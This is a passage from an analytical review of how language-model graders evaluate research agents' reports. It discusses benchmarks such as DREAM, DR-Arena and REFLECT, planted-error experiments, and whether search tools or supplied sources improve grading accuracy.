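Ben Avraham and colleagues then graded three open-source agents on 231 questions from three benchmarks. The agents were LangChain's Open Deep Research running on GPT-5, Smolagents' Open Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6, and Tongyi Deep Research. The scores below are out of 100.

| Measure | LangChain | Smolagents | Tongyi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing quality | 62.2 | 64.0 | 61.7 |
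| Factuality | 44.6 | 58.2 | 55.1 |
| Citation integrity | 15.9 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| Domain authoritativeness | 85.1 | 18.0 | 3.4 |
| Key-information coverage | 66.0 | 76.0 | 58.0 |
| Reasoning quality | 57.3 | 69.2 | 45.5 |

The Smolagents and Tongyi agents have middling factuality but almost no citation integrity. This is possible because the factuality workflow finds its own evidence and doesn't use the report's citations. Tongyi's agent cited nothing on two of the three benchmarks, and Smolagents' agent rarely attributed its claims to a source, so readers can seldom trace even the correct facts.

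LangChain's agent has the opposite problem. It cited sources for roughly 75% to 80% of its claims, but the cited pages often didn't support them. The researchers put its citation faithfulness at about 10% to 20%. That range must be rough, because even 10% faithfulness with 75% attribution would give a citation integrity of 17.6, and the agent scored below that on two of the three benchmarks. It also had the highest score for domain authoritativeness, so the sites it cited were reputable.

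Tongyi's score of 3.4 out of 100 for domain authoritativeness mostly reflects missing sources, not bad ones. The lowest rating a site can get is 1 out of 10, so any report that cites a site scores at least 10. An average of 3.4 is possible only if many reports got zero because they cited nothing. The citation integrity score already penalizes that omission, so the agent loses points for it twice.

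This double penalty matters when the six scores are combined into one. An unweighted average puts LangChain's agent first with 55, ahead of Smolagents' with 48, although Smolagents' agent did better on writing, factuality, coverage and reasoning. A user who mainly wants correct and complete answers would be better served by Smolagents' agent.

The writing scores differ by barely two points, so they hardly separate the agents. Writing was also the only measure on which the ranking changed when the researchers tried other grading models. Factuality differs by more than 13 points and coverage by 18.

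### DR-Arena: writing the question from the answer

Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DR-Arena*, designed a grader that does its research before it asks the question. A single model, which they call the examiner, runs a contest between two agents:

1. The examiner takes a topic from Google Trends, finds an informative web page on it and downloads that page and some of the pages it links to.
2. From these pages it writes a question and a checklist of correct answers. The question leaves out the main names, so that the agents have to work out what it is about. In one example they had to identify a handheld game console from 1989 by its description and compare its batteries with those of two rivals.
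3. Both agents answer. The examiner compares their answers with the checklist and then considers presentation and usefulness.
4. If one agent wins narrowly, the next question targets the loser's weakness, either in reasoning or in gathering details. If both did well, the next question is harder, and if both did badly, it is easier. The contest ends when one agent wins decisively, builds up a large enough lead or reaches the limit on rounds.

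DREAM starts with a user's question and has to find out what a good answer would contain. DR-Arena's examiner already has the answer when it writes the question, which makes grading much easier. But this only works for questions built from a set of linked pages, because users who bring their own questions, such as a compliance officer asking about TikTok, don't supply the answers.

In both designs, most of the research goes into writing the criteria. Gao and colleagues tested the checklist's contribution by removing it and letting the examiner judge from its own knowledge, with optional search. They compared how the examiner ranked six agents, with and without the checklist, to the ranking on Search Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes. The rank correlation was 0.94 with the checklist and 0.83 without it. With only six agents, 0.94 means that two neighbors have swapped places, and three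 such swaps would give 0.83. The result favors the checklist, but a couple of close contests could account for the difference.

The checklists also contained errors. Two computer science students reviewed 64 rounds and judged 89.1% of the checklists factually correct. The examiner sometimes overruled a checklist from memory, with mixed results. When a checklist named the wrong runner-up in a 2007 poll on video game characters, the examiner noticed the error and gave the round to the agent with the right answer. In another round, the checklist correctly named *Final Fantasy VII* as the winner of a 2005 poll on the best game, but the examiner misremembered the winner as *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* and gave the round to the agent that had made the same mistake. A search could have settled either case. DREAM's coverage measure has a similar weakness, because the model that marks the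 checklist cannot look up whether an item is correct.

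## Experiments that plant errors in reports

To test whether a grader notices errors, a researcher can take a report that seems sound, add a known error to a copy, and have the grader score both. If the error matters to what the grader measures, the copy should score lower. This avoids a major difficulty in testing graders, because nobody has to decide which of two good reports is better.

A researcher could take a correct report about TikTok and change only the deadline, from 23 January 2026 to 19 January 2025. If a grader gives both versions 8 out of 10, it has either missed the change or given it no weight.

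### Reports that are out of date

Ben Avraham and colleagues tested DREAM in three experiments of this kind. For one, they chose 20 questions with fast-changing answers, such as who will run Disney next, where Nvidia ranks by market value and how close TikTok is to a ban. An open-source research agent wrote three reports on each question. One used information current as of December 2025. For the other two, the researchers set a cutoff of 1 January 2025 or 1 January 2024 in the agent's instructions and filtered later pages out of its search results.

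| Average score | Current report | January 2025 cutoff | January 2024 cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM, key-information coverage | 79.35 | 44.80 | 22.34 |
| RACE, comprehensiveness | 50.02 | 50.04 | 44.81 |
| RACE, insight | 50.54 | 48.78 | 41.68 |

Coverage was lower for the January 2025 report than for the current one on 18 of the 20 questions. RACE's comprehensiveness score was lower on only 10, no better than chance. On a question about the leadership of the Catholic Church, RACE scored the current report 48.29 and the older reports 53.80 and 55.75, even though both were written before Pope Francis died in April 2025. Coverage on that question fell from 64 to zero.

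Two odd results distort RACE's averages. The January 2025 report on the US government's bitcoin reserve scored 79.21 for comprehensiveness, while the current one scored 48.34. Without that question, RACE's average would have fallen slightly, from 50.1 to 48.5. The January 2024 report on Sudan's civil war scored zero on all three measures, which suggests that the agent produced nothing usable. Without that question, the average for the oldest reports would have been 47.2, so RACE's penalty for two-year-old information was even smaller than the table suggests.

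The large fall in coverage is less impressive than it looks, because a checklist of recent facts has to fail an old report. Seven of the 14 items on the TikTok checklist concern events after 1 January 2025:

- the current deadline
- the number of days left until it
- the joint-venture deal
- the ownership of the joint venture
- the Supreme Court's ruling
- TikTok's brief shutdown
- President Trump's extensions.

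A report with the January 2025 cutoff could therefore score at most 50 on this checklist. It scored 50, so it apparently lost marks only because of its cutoff date.

The experiment confirms that DREAM's agent can find recent facts and turn them into criteria. But a static model applies those criteria, so the result is stronger evidence for using up-to-date criteria than for giving the grader tools while it reads the report.

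### Flawed reasoning

For the second experiment, Ben Avraham and colleagues wrote ten questions that call for analysis, such as how a heatwave would affect demand for ice cream and how quantum computing might change financial risk modeling. The same research agent wrote two reports on each question from the same sources: a sound one and an equally fluent one with deliberate flaws, such as circular arguments, unsupported causal claims, false equivalences and cherry-picked evidence.

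DREAM's reasoning score was about 40% lower for the flawed reports on average, while RACE's score was about 9% lower. RACE scored several of the flawed reports higher than their sound counterparts.

Part of this gap comes from the scales. RACE scores a report relative to a reference answer, which compresses differences. If a sound report matches the reference, it scores 50. A 9% fall takes that score to 45.5, which requires the report's underlying marks to fall by about 17%. It may therefore be fairer to compare the 40% with 17% than with 9%.

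The remaining gap may not come from DREAM's tools. DREAM's reasoning rubric penalizes much the same flaws that the researchers planted, while RACE has to judge everything about a report at once. A circular argument is also visible in the text, so a static model with DREAM's rubric and questions might have found many of the flaws, but the researchers did not test one.

### False claims with matching citations

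The third experiment used 15 pairs of claims, each made up of a true claim with a reliable source and a false claim with a source that agreed with it. Ben Avraham and colleagues started with the 15 true claims and replaced more and more of them with the false versions. They gave the claims directly to FACT and to DREAM's factuality check, skipping the step that extracts claims from a report.

FACT's score stayed near 100% even when every claim was false. DREAM's factuality score fell almost in step with the share of false claims.

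FACT's result was certain in advance because the researchers had picked sources that would pass a citation check. It doesn't show how often real reports contain false claims that their cited sources support.

DREAM's result is more informative, but most of its false claims were easy ones, such as that the Earth is flat, that humans lived alongside dinosaurs and that people use only 10% of their brains. A language model could reject these from its training without searching. The experiment didn't include the obvious comparison, a static model that judges whether each claim is true. At least one label is also debatable. The list counts as false the claim that electric cars "may increase emissions" because of battery mining and refining, but a careful grader could dispute that label because the claim says only "may".

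All three experiments are small, with 20 questions, 10 questions and 15 pairs of claims. DREAM's developers also chose both the faults and the graders they compared it with. In each experiment, they compared a measure designed to catch the fault with one designed for something else. The results are good evidence that RACE and FACT miss these faults, but weaker evidence that a grader needs tools to catch them.

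### REFLECT: one small fault at a time

*Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of static graders. Its benchmark, REFLECT, has 472 pairs, each with an original and a copy containing one fault. The benchmark covers 17 types of fault, in the agent's trace as well as in its final report.

| Part of the work | Pairs | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in the trace | 140 | The agent searches again for a dark matter experiment it has already covered, instead of moving on to another one |
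| Tool use in the trace | 132 | A search leaves out a restriction that the user asked for |
| Final report | 200 | "Selenate" becomes "selenite", a different compound, in a claim about fertilizer |

The researchers made each pair in four steps:

1. They took traces and reports from existing research agents, including answers to DeepResearch Bench questions.
2. They picked one step or passage and checked that it did not already contain the fault they wanted to plant. The rest of the work could contain other errors, but both versions would share them.
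3. A language model rewrote only that part, following a definition of the fault and keeping the text plausible.
4. Automatic filters removed unusable pairs. Two annotators with graduate-level training in language processing then checked that the copy had the fault, that the original didn't, and that the edit had added no other major fault. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.86, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

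Each grader scored the two versions separately, and its answer counted as correct only if it gave the original a higher score, so a tie counted as a miss. This rule is sensible for a grader that has to choose the better of two reports or reward an agent in training, because a tie gives no reason to prefer the original.

None of the 14 models did well. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B had the best result for reasoning, at 45.7%, and GPT-5.3-Codex had the best results for tool use, at 54.5%, and reports, at 47.5%. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, did not score the original higher in any of the 140 reasoning pairs.

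Because of ties, 50% isn't the chance level here, and graders with the same accuracy can behave very differently. Suppose a grader scores the original higher than the damaged copy in 46 of 100 pairs. If the other 54 are ties, it misses many faults but never prefers a damaged copy. If it scores the copy higher in 46 pairs and ties the remaining 8, it does no better than chance. REFLECT's accuracy figures combine ties with wrong preferences, so they don't distinguish these graders.

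Some of the planted faults are tiny. One changes "admits" to "admit" in one sentence of a report on differential equations, and a grader that marks reports from 1 to 5 could reasonably ignore that. Another swaps two citation numbers, which a grader may be unable to detect without opening both sources. A miss can therefore mean that the grader overlooked the fault, that it saw the fault but didn't lower its mark, or that the report alone didn't contain enough information to reveal it.

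People also struggle to spot planted errors. For *DeepFact*, specialists who had published in the relevant fields checked claims from research agents' reports. The researchers hid test claims among these claims, and four-fifths of the test claims were unsupported because of a planted error. Without help from an agent, the specialists labeled only 60.8% of the test claims correctly.

REFLECT's graders couldn't search, so the benchmark shows that static graders are weak at this task, but not that tools would fix this weakness. A search tool might help with the fertilizer claim or the swapped citations, but it would do little for a grader that fails to notice an agent repeating itself.

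### Larger faults and newer models

Small faults and older models don't fully explain these results. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) planted seven faults that were easier to notice, each in a separate copy of a data science project. Seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, graded each copy three times. They read all the project's files, including the code, and a record of what happened when the code ran.

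| Version of the project | Average mark (%) |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 95 |
| Table reference that leads nowhere | 95 |
| Wrong data source named | 93 |
| Association presented as a causal effect | 93 |
| Wrong main result in the headline | 92 |
| Tests that check nothing | 92 |
| Adjustment described in the paper but missing from the model | 90 |
| Invented data described as downloaded | 14 |

Only invented data made a large difference, because the rubric gives zero to any project that uses generated data in the main paper. Six of the seven models applied this rule every time, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the project full marks.

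The other differences are small compared with the graders' inconsistency. When the same model marked the same project three times in the main experiment, its scores differed by almost 4 points on average. A reader would rarely be able to tell from a single mark that the headline result was wrong.

The rubric partly explains this, because it adds up 26 items and a fault that loses marks on only one or two can barely change the total. The graders may have noticed the wrong headline and mentioned it in their comments, but Alexander reports only the marks for this test. A developer who wants to catch serious errors could add a separate rule for them, like the rubric's rule for invented data.

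### Judging small pieces instead of the whole

If an overall mark hides small faults, judging smaller pieces should help. Wang, He and colleagues tested this with four of their models. The grader scored a single step of a trace, seeing only the earlier steps, or a single passage of a report. The table gives the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, for graders that used a rubric.

| Model | Whole reasoning trace | One step | Whole report | One passage |
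|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 55.7% | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 55.4% | 32.5% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 20.0% | 14.5% | 34.0% |

Grading smaller pieces also helped every model that graded without a rubric, by 3 to 34 points. But some faults were easier to see in the whole work. A passage that drifts off topic can look fine by itself, and so can a reflection that only restates the task.

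Splitting the report into passages was not always enough. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 56.9% on passages when it used a rubric to score separate qualities, but only 23.2% when it gave one overall score. Splitting the report seems to work well when combined with narrow questions.

These gains required no search. Some of DREAM's advantage over RACE could also come from asking about one thing at a time rather than from search, since DREAM's coverage checklist and reasoning questions are much narrower than RACE's criteria.

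REFLECT doesn't measure how false alarms add up over a whole report. The benchmark directs the grader to the piece that changed, but a grader of real reports has to check every piece. Suppose a sound report has 50 passages and the grader has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each one. It will raise 2.5 false alarms per report on average, and if its mistakes are independent, only about 8% of such reports will have none.

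### False alarms on sound work

A grader that penalizes planted errors heavily may penalize sound work just as heavily. The experiments on DREAM and REFLECT mostly compare a sound version with a damaged one, so they show little about how often that happens. DREAM's test of cited claims included a batch of 15 true ones, and its score closely tracked the share of true claims, which suggests few false alarms. But 15 well-known facts are weak evidence of how DREAM would treat a specialist report.

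*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) shows that a test without correct cases can be misleading. The study planted faults in the work of an AI agent that uses patient records. Some faults left the agent's final answer unchanged, so graders that saw only this answer could not tell those cases from correct ones. Yet they flagged 56% of the correct cases. If the test had included only faulty cases, the graders would have appeared to catch more than half of these faults.

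Tools can also make a grader flag more genuine material as false. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested whether models can recognize false entries in reference lists, such as invented papers or real ones with the wrong authors. With access to publication databases, GPT-5.1 caught 96.7% of the false entries, up from 83.7% without it. But it also wrongly flagged 47.8% of the genuine entries, up from 41.1%, so balanced accuracy rose only from 0.71 to 0.74. At these rates, in a paper with 98 genuine references and 2 invented ones, the model with tools would usually catch both invented references but also flag about 47 genuine ones.

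Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones, since designers usually plant errors they have thought of, and their checks cover the same ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested checks on answers that a model gets by querying a database. When the researchers planted errors of the kinds a language model was supposed to catch, the system withheld 70% to 90% of the faulty answers. It withheld only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers. Even the higher figures overstate how well the system detected planted errors, because it had already withheld a third or more of the same answers before the researchers altered them.

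Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, though on scientific papers instead of research agents' reports. They planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and affected citations, mathematics, numbers or the general argument. The reviewing systems also received clean copies, and most systems had false-positive rates below 10% on these.

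The reviewers had to list problems rather than give a score. With detailed instructions but no tools, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and 81% of those in the machine learning papers. These rates are well above REFLECT's, which suggests that static graders do better when they have to list errors than when they only give a score. The errors and texts also differed, so the comparison is rough.

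Zubeldia and colleagues included their own reviewer, Skepthical, which always retrieves and reads the cited papers. In astrophysics, it found 21 of the 45 citation errors, while no other system found more than 12. In machine learning, it found 24 of 45, while three systems that weren't required to retrieve papers found 26 or 27. The researchers suggest that reading the sources added less in machine learning because the models already contained more knowledge of that literature. Skepthical also combines models from three companies, so its lead in astrophysics may not come entirely from retrieval.

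## Experiments that switch the grader's tools on and off

Running the same grader on the same material with and without tools tests more directly what the tools add. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers et al., 2025) did this for several kinds of task. The graders compared two answers to the same question and picked the better one. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the grader's choice matched the known label, so guessing would score about 50%.

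### How the grader chooses its tools

The system works in three steps:

1. A model answers short questions about each answer, such as whether it contains arithmetic that needs careful checking. The replies determine which tools to run.
2. Each chosen tool examines the answer and returns its findings.
3. The model reads both answers together with the findings, explains its reasoning and picks the better answer.

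If no tool seems useful, the system returns the verdict of the baseline, an ordinary grader without tools. If tools seem useful for only one of the two answers, it uses the baseline half the time.

The system has three tools. The fact checker, which builds on the earlier system SAFE, splits an answer into separate facts, rewrites each one to make sense by itself, and checks it with up to three web searches. The code tool runs programs in OpenAI's code interpreter and can write extra tests for them. The math checker uses the same interpreter with instructions to check calculations. Findeis and colleagues added it because the code tool worked poorly on math in early trials.

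The experiments used four baselines. Two used a plain prompt that asked GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4o, both older OpenAI models, which answer was better. The other two were the widely used grading setups AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard. ArenaHard gives GPT-4o longer instructions and has it write its own answer before comparing the two it is grading.

Some existing test sets were too easy to show an improvement, so the researchers built three harder ones:

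- For long factual answers, GPT-4o mini wrote two answers to each of 100 questions. The researchers then changed one to three facts, such as names, dates or numbers, in one of them.
- For hard code, they took 310 competition programming problems and paired a correct solution from the original dataset with a failed attempt by GPT-4.
- For hard mathematics, they took 116 school-level word problems that GPT-4o had got wrong and paired the correct solution with GPT-4o's wrong one.

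### Results for facts, code and mathematics

The table shows some of the results, along with those from RewardMATH, an existing set of 483 mathematics problems.

| Task | Baseline | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, plain prompt | 63 | 81 |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, ArenaHard | 78 | 80 |
| Hard code | GPT-3.5-Turbo, plain prompt | 31 | 71 |
| Hard code | GPT-4o, ArenaHard | 38 | 72 |
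| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, plain prompt | 75 | 93 |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, ArenaHard | 88 | 93 |

On long factual answers, tools raised the grader's score with the plain prompt by 18 points. But switching to the ArenaHard prompt raised the score by 15 points without tools, and adding tools then raised it by only two more, or two pairs out of 100.

The second row doesn't show how the ArenaHard prompt itself would perform with search results. The tool-using system has its own prompts for every step and falls back on the baseline for only about 2% of the factual pairs, so the scores of 81 and 80 come from almost the same grader. A grader that combined ArenaHard's instructions with the fact checker's findings might do better than either.

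The gains were largest on hard coding tasks. Without tools, all four baselines picked the correct program in only 26% to 42% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. Every wrong program came from GPT-4, and Findeis and colleagues suggest that the graders, also OpenAI models, preferred code that resembled their own. Some of the gain may therefore come from overriding this preference. With tools, ArenaHard's score rose from 38% to 72%. Random guessing would have raised it to 50%, but the other 22 points required information about which program worked.

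A better prompt couldn't supply the output of a new program. That output isn't on the web or in the model's training data, so the grader has to run the program or trace it by hand.

On the 116 hard word problems, the tool-using graders scored only around 56, and the ArenaHard grader, which has no tools, scored higher than all of them. GPT-4o had failed all 116 problems, so a grader running on GPT-4o was judging its own mistakes. Running code can check a calculation but may not help a model that has misunderstood the question. Two of the problems had wrong labels, too few to change the result.

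Tools did help with both prompts on RewardMATH. The baselines already scored 75 and 88, so GPT-4o could judge most of the problems without tools. Tools may be more useful for catching slips in solutions to problems the grader understands than for judging problems it doesn't.

### When tools were unnecessary or harmful

Findeis and colleagues also tested the system on chat and safety questions from RewardBench, a general set of answer pairs. The system's tools weren't designed for these questions, and it reverted to the baseline for 74% of them. Scores fell by no more than about two points.

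The system did worse on easy code. GPT-4-class baselines got more than 97% of those pairs right, and tools lowered the scores by up to nine points. When a grader is already right on 97 of 100 pairs, a tool can fix at most three verdicts, so even a small error rate in the tool can introduce more mistakes than it fixes. The researchers suspect that the code interpreter introduced such errors. Tools still improved scores on short factual answers and simple mathematics, though some gains were very small.

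Findeis and colleagues then inspected 30 chat and safety pairs on which the system had used tools and reached the wrong verdict. In nine cases it had chosen the wrong tool. For example, it fact-checked two responses to a dangerous request and chose the more accurate one, when it should have chosen the one that refused. The baseline was also wrong in 18 of the 30 cases, including six of the nine where the system chose the wrong tool. The baseline was apparently right in the other 12, so using tools seems to have made those verdicts worse. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often tools corrected a verdict. They recommend activating a tool only for a narrow range of tasks where it is very likely to help.

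Giving GPT-4o web search and a code interpreter without the rest of the system did not notably improve its scores as a grader on any of the four datasets tested. With the ArenaHard prompt, it also often ignored the required output format, which left many verdicts unusable.

They didn't test a grader that follows the same procedure without tools, such as one that splits an answer into facts and judges each from memory. Judging smaller pieces helped REFLECT's graders without any search, so some of the fact checker's gain could come from splitting the answer.

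### One search or several

In *SAGE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2025) separated the effect of giving a grader search from the effect of how the grader uses it. They tested graders on short answers to factual questions. Their full system, SAGE, writes a search query, summarizes the results, considers whether they settle the question, and writes the next query to fill any gaps. It gives a verdict after three rounds.

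The table shows how well four versions of the grader agreed with the majority of three graduate researchers, who had reference answers. All four versions used GPT-4o mini. The figures are again Cohen's kappa. AmbigQA has ambiguous questions, and HotpotQA has questions that require facts from more than one page.

| Grader | AmbigQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| One search, results passed straight to the grader | 0.65 | 0.58 |
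| One search, with a summary and reflection | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Three rounds of search, summary and reflection | 0.91 | 0.70 |

A single search accounts for about half of the total gain on AmbigQA and 63% on HotpotQA. The rest comes from using search better, though part of that remaining gain still comes from new evidence, because the second and third rounds retrieve more pages.

The choice of search service also mattered. These results used Serper. With Tavily instead, the full system's kappa on AmbigQA fell from 0.91 to 0.70. A single Tavily search on HotpotQA gave a kappa of 0.36, slightly worse than no search.

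Search helped most when the grader's knowledge was likely to be out of date. Badshah and colleagues had three models grade GPT-4o mini's answers to questions from FreshQA, which tests for outdated knowledge, and TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions. They measured the graders' accuracy against verdicts from GPT-4, which compared each answer with a reference. The full system raised the three models' accuracy by 22, 19 and 13 points on FreshQA, but changed it by only +2, 0 and −1 points on TriviaQA.

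The same researchers later tested newer but smaller models. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, let a grader search only when it was unsure:

1. The grader judges an answer from memory. If its uncertainty is low enough, the verdict stands.
2. If not, a program searches the web for the question and gives the grader the top three results, and the grader judges again.
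3. If the grader is still too uncertain, it gives no verdict.

The researchers used labeled examples to set the two uncertainty limits so that no more than a chosen share of the verdicts should be wrong. They then measured how many answers the grader could judge within that error limit.

With a limit of 20%, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B could judge 7% of its own answers to Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, from memory and 82% with search. When it graded answers from Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, search raised the share from 22% to only 47%. Search therefore helped less when the subject was stronger than the grader.

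An error rate of 20% is too high for many uses. With a limit of 5%, Qwen3-8B could judge only 12% of its own TriviaQA answers and almost none of its answers on the other three datasets, even with search. Search also made the graders less certain in 14% to 29% of cases.

### Search features built into commercial models

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested the search features that companies build into their models. The models had to reproduce the verdicts of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization, on about 6,000 claims. PolitiFact uses six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The researchers calculated an F1 score for each label and averaged the six.

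The search version of GPT-4o scored 0.50 higher than the ordinary version, and the search version of GPT-4o mini scored 0.35 higher. Google's Gemini models did worse with search switched on. The Gemini comparison is cleaner because Google's search feature can be switched on and off for the same model, while OpenAI's search models are separate versions that could differ in other ways.

The companies' models also used search very differently. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a link in only 14 of more than 6,000 responses. GPT-4o's search version included one in 64% of its responses, and 46% of its responses linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim, which contains the verdict. Much of its gain may therefore come from finding that verdict. A grader checking a new research report will often have no such article.

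Longer reasoning did not make up for a lack of evidence. Models built to reason before answering did little better than ordinary ones, and those that did better gained only 0.06 on average.

Newer models don't necessarily gain much from tools either, as GPT-5.1's small improvement in the HALLMARK test showed.

### Tools for writing the criteria

A grader can also use tools before it sees a report, when it writes the criteria. Ben Avraham and colleagues compared three ways of writing DREAM's criteria: a plain model working in one step, an agent working in several steps without outside information, and the same agent with search and other retrieval tools. Experts and non-experts rated the criteria from 1 to 3 for relevance, clarity and verifiability (whether someone could objectively check them). For the reasoning questions, they also rated whether the validation plan was sound. The researchers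 converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rating | Plain model | Agent without retrieval | Agent with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key facts, average | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Key facts, verifiability | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Reasoning questions, average | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Reasoning questions, verifiability | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Reasoning questions, soundness of the plan | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

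For key facts, retrieval accounts for 0.09 of the total gain of 0.13, or about 70%. For reasoning questions, working in several steps accounts for 0.14 of the 0.23 gain, or about 60%. This makes sense, since a model can plan how to test an argument without looking anything up, but it can't write a criterion about TikTok's current deadline without knowing the date.

The split is only approximate. The raters agreed moderately on relevance and clarity, and more strongly on verifiability and the soundness of the plans. Ben Avraham and colleagues think that much of the disagreement arose because the two versions without retrieval wrote similar criteria. The advantage of retrieval is therefore more certain than that of working in several steps. The raters judged only the criteria, so the study doesn't show how much the better criteria improved report grading.

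### Comparing graders that differ in more than their tools

You and colleagues compared agentic graders with non-agentic ones on three sets of answer pairs and found no consistent advantage for the agentic graders. The sets were JudgeBench; RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning; and RM-Bench, which tests whether graders notice subtle errors when the style of the answers varies. The table gives the overall scores.

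| Grader | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge | Agentic | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
| Agentic Reward Model | Agentic | 87.6 | 64.9 | 51.9 |
| Multi-Agent Verification | Agentic | 82.9 | 66.9 | 44.8 |
| VerifiAgent | Agentic | 68.9 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
| Themis | Agentic | 52.0 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| Think-RM | Non-agentic | 86.0 | 73.9 | 64.6 |
| RRM | Non-agentic | 82.2 | 70.4 | 67.0 |
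| RM-R1 | Non-agentic | 80.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 |

Only one agentic grader, TIR-Judge, clearly beat the non-agentic ones on RM-Bench. The other four scored below every non-agentic grader. TIR-Judge can run code as it reasons, but its training or underlying model may explain much of its lead. It beat the best non-agentic grader by 12 points on code and 8 on mathematics, but also by 11 on chat, where running code should help much less.

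Themis, a grader trained to use tools including web search and a code interpreter, did about as well as guessing on all three sets. Findeis and colleagues had separately found that it did no better than chance on their own data, where it scored between 48.0 and 49.5. They couldn't rule out a mistake in their setup, and Themis's code tool needs ready-made tests that their data didn't include.

The graders' different models and training are not the only reason why the comparison can't isolate the effect of tools:

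- Not all the agentic graders look for outside evidence. Multi-Agent Verification, for example, has several models check different aspects of an answer and then combines their approvals.
- You and colleagues copied some scores from the original papers and produced others themselves by running the published code.
- All the graders use small models, with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to larger ones.

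Tools also can't help much on fixed answer pairs, since a grader can often choose between the answers without outside evidence. The score counts only the final choice, so it doesn't show whether the grader found the right evidence or guessed. A test set of reports on current events, some of them out of date, could produce a very different ranking.

### How much of the gain requires tools

In tests by Findeis and colleagues, a better prompt produced most of the improvement that tools did on two tasks. The ArenaHard prompt accounted for 15 of the 18 points gained on long factual answers and 12.5 of the 17.3 points gained on RewardMATH. On hard code, no prompt brought the score above 42, while tools brought it to 72.

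These shares depend on which improvement is added first. A developer who adds tools to the plain prompt would credit the tools with all 18 points on long factual answers. Prompts and tools can partly replace each other because both help when the model knows a fact but fails to use it. For example, one pair of answers in this test differs on whether the Leaning Tower of Pisa has eight stories or nine. A model may well know the right number and only need something to make it recall it.

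Prompts can't supply information that the model lacks, which is why tools helped a lot with hard code and FreshQA but hardly at all with TriviaQA. Research reports often deal with recent events and obscure details, so grading their facts probably depends on tools more than the test with long factual answers suggests. Grading their reasoning may depend more on asking narrow, well-planned questions, as the ratings of DREAM's criteria indicate.

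This remains an inference, because none of these experiments had the same grader score whole research reports with and without tools. Most also used models from 2024 or small open models. A stronger model would get more established facts right without searching, so tools should help it less with those. It might also use tools well with less guidance, so they could help it more with recent facts.

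## Experiments that hand the grader the evidence instead of tools

A grader doesn't have to search for a fact if someone supplies it. Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho tested how far supplying the facts can replace using a better grader. They ran the same grading model on the same texts with and without the source material the texts had to agree with, such as a news article or a set of retrieved passages. These tests included the assistant's wrong answer about the cost of a second-story addition, which the grader caught only when it could read the passages.

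The experiments used seven public datasets. Gemini 2.5 Flash did most of the grading, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also graded in some of the tests. Opus costs about 17 times as much as Gemini for input text and 10 times as much for output text.

### The same grader with and without the source

| Test | Graders | Measure | Without source | With source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims checked against documents (LLM-AggreFact) | All three | Balanced accuracy | 0.565–0.587 | 0.775–0.795 |
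| Answers based on retrieved passages (RAGTruth) | All three | F1 | 0.185–0.217 | 0.336–0.476 |
| Sentences in news summaries (FRANK) | Gemini | Balanced accuracy | 0.565 | 0.769 |
| Dialogue (HaluEval) | Gemini | Balanced accuracy | 0.614 | 0.639 |
| Summaries of long documents (HaluEval) | Gemini | Balanced accuracy | 0.689 | 0.700 |

On the first two tests, the worst grader with the source beat the best grader without it. On LLM-AggreFact, giving graders the source raised balanced accuracy by about 0.2, while the choice of grader changed it by only about 0.02.

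The low scores without a source are partly a result of the test's design. The LLM-AggreFact labels record whether a particular document supports a claim, so a grader that can't see the document has to guess. The scores with the source are more informative. Even with the right document, all three graders got about one claim in five wrong, and the expensive model did hardly better than the cheap one. The labels measure something close to citation faithfulness, so these results provide little evidence about factual correctness.

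On the news summaries, giving the grader the source article mainly prevented false alarms. Without the article, Gemini flagged 93% of the faulty sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With it, Gemini flagged 84% of the faulty sentences and 31% of the correct ones. On RAGTruth, the source's effect on recall depended on how the researchers matched the grader's complaints to the errors people had marked. Under a lenient rule, the source raised recall from 65% to 91%. Under a strict rule that looked for overlap with quoted text, recall fell from 95% to 92%. The strict rule gave credit for quoting a faulty passage even if the complaint missed what was wrong with it, and graders without the source quoted a lot.

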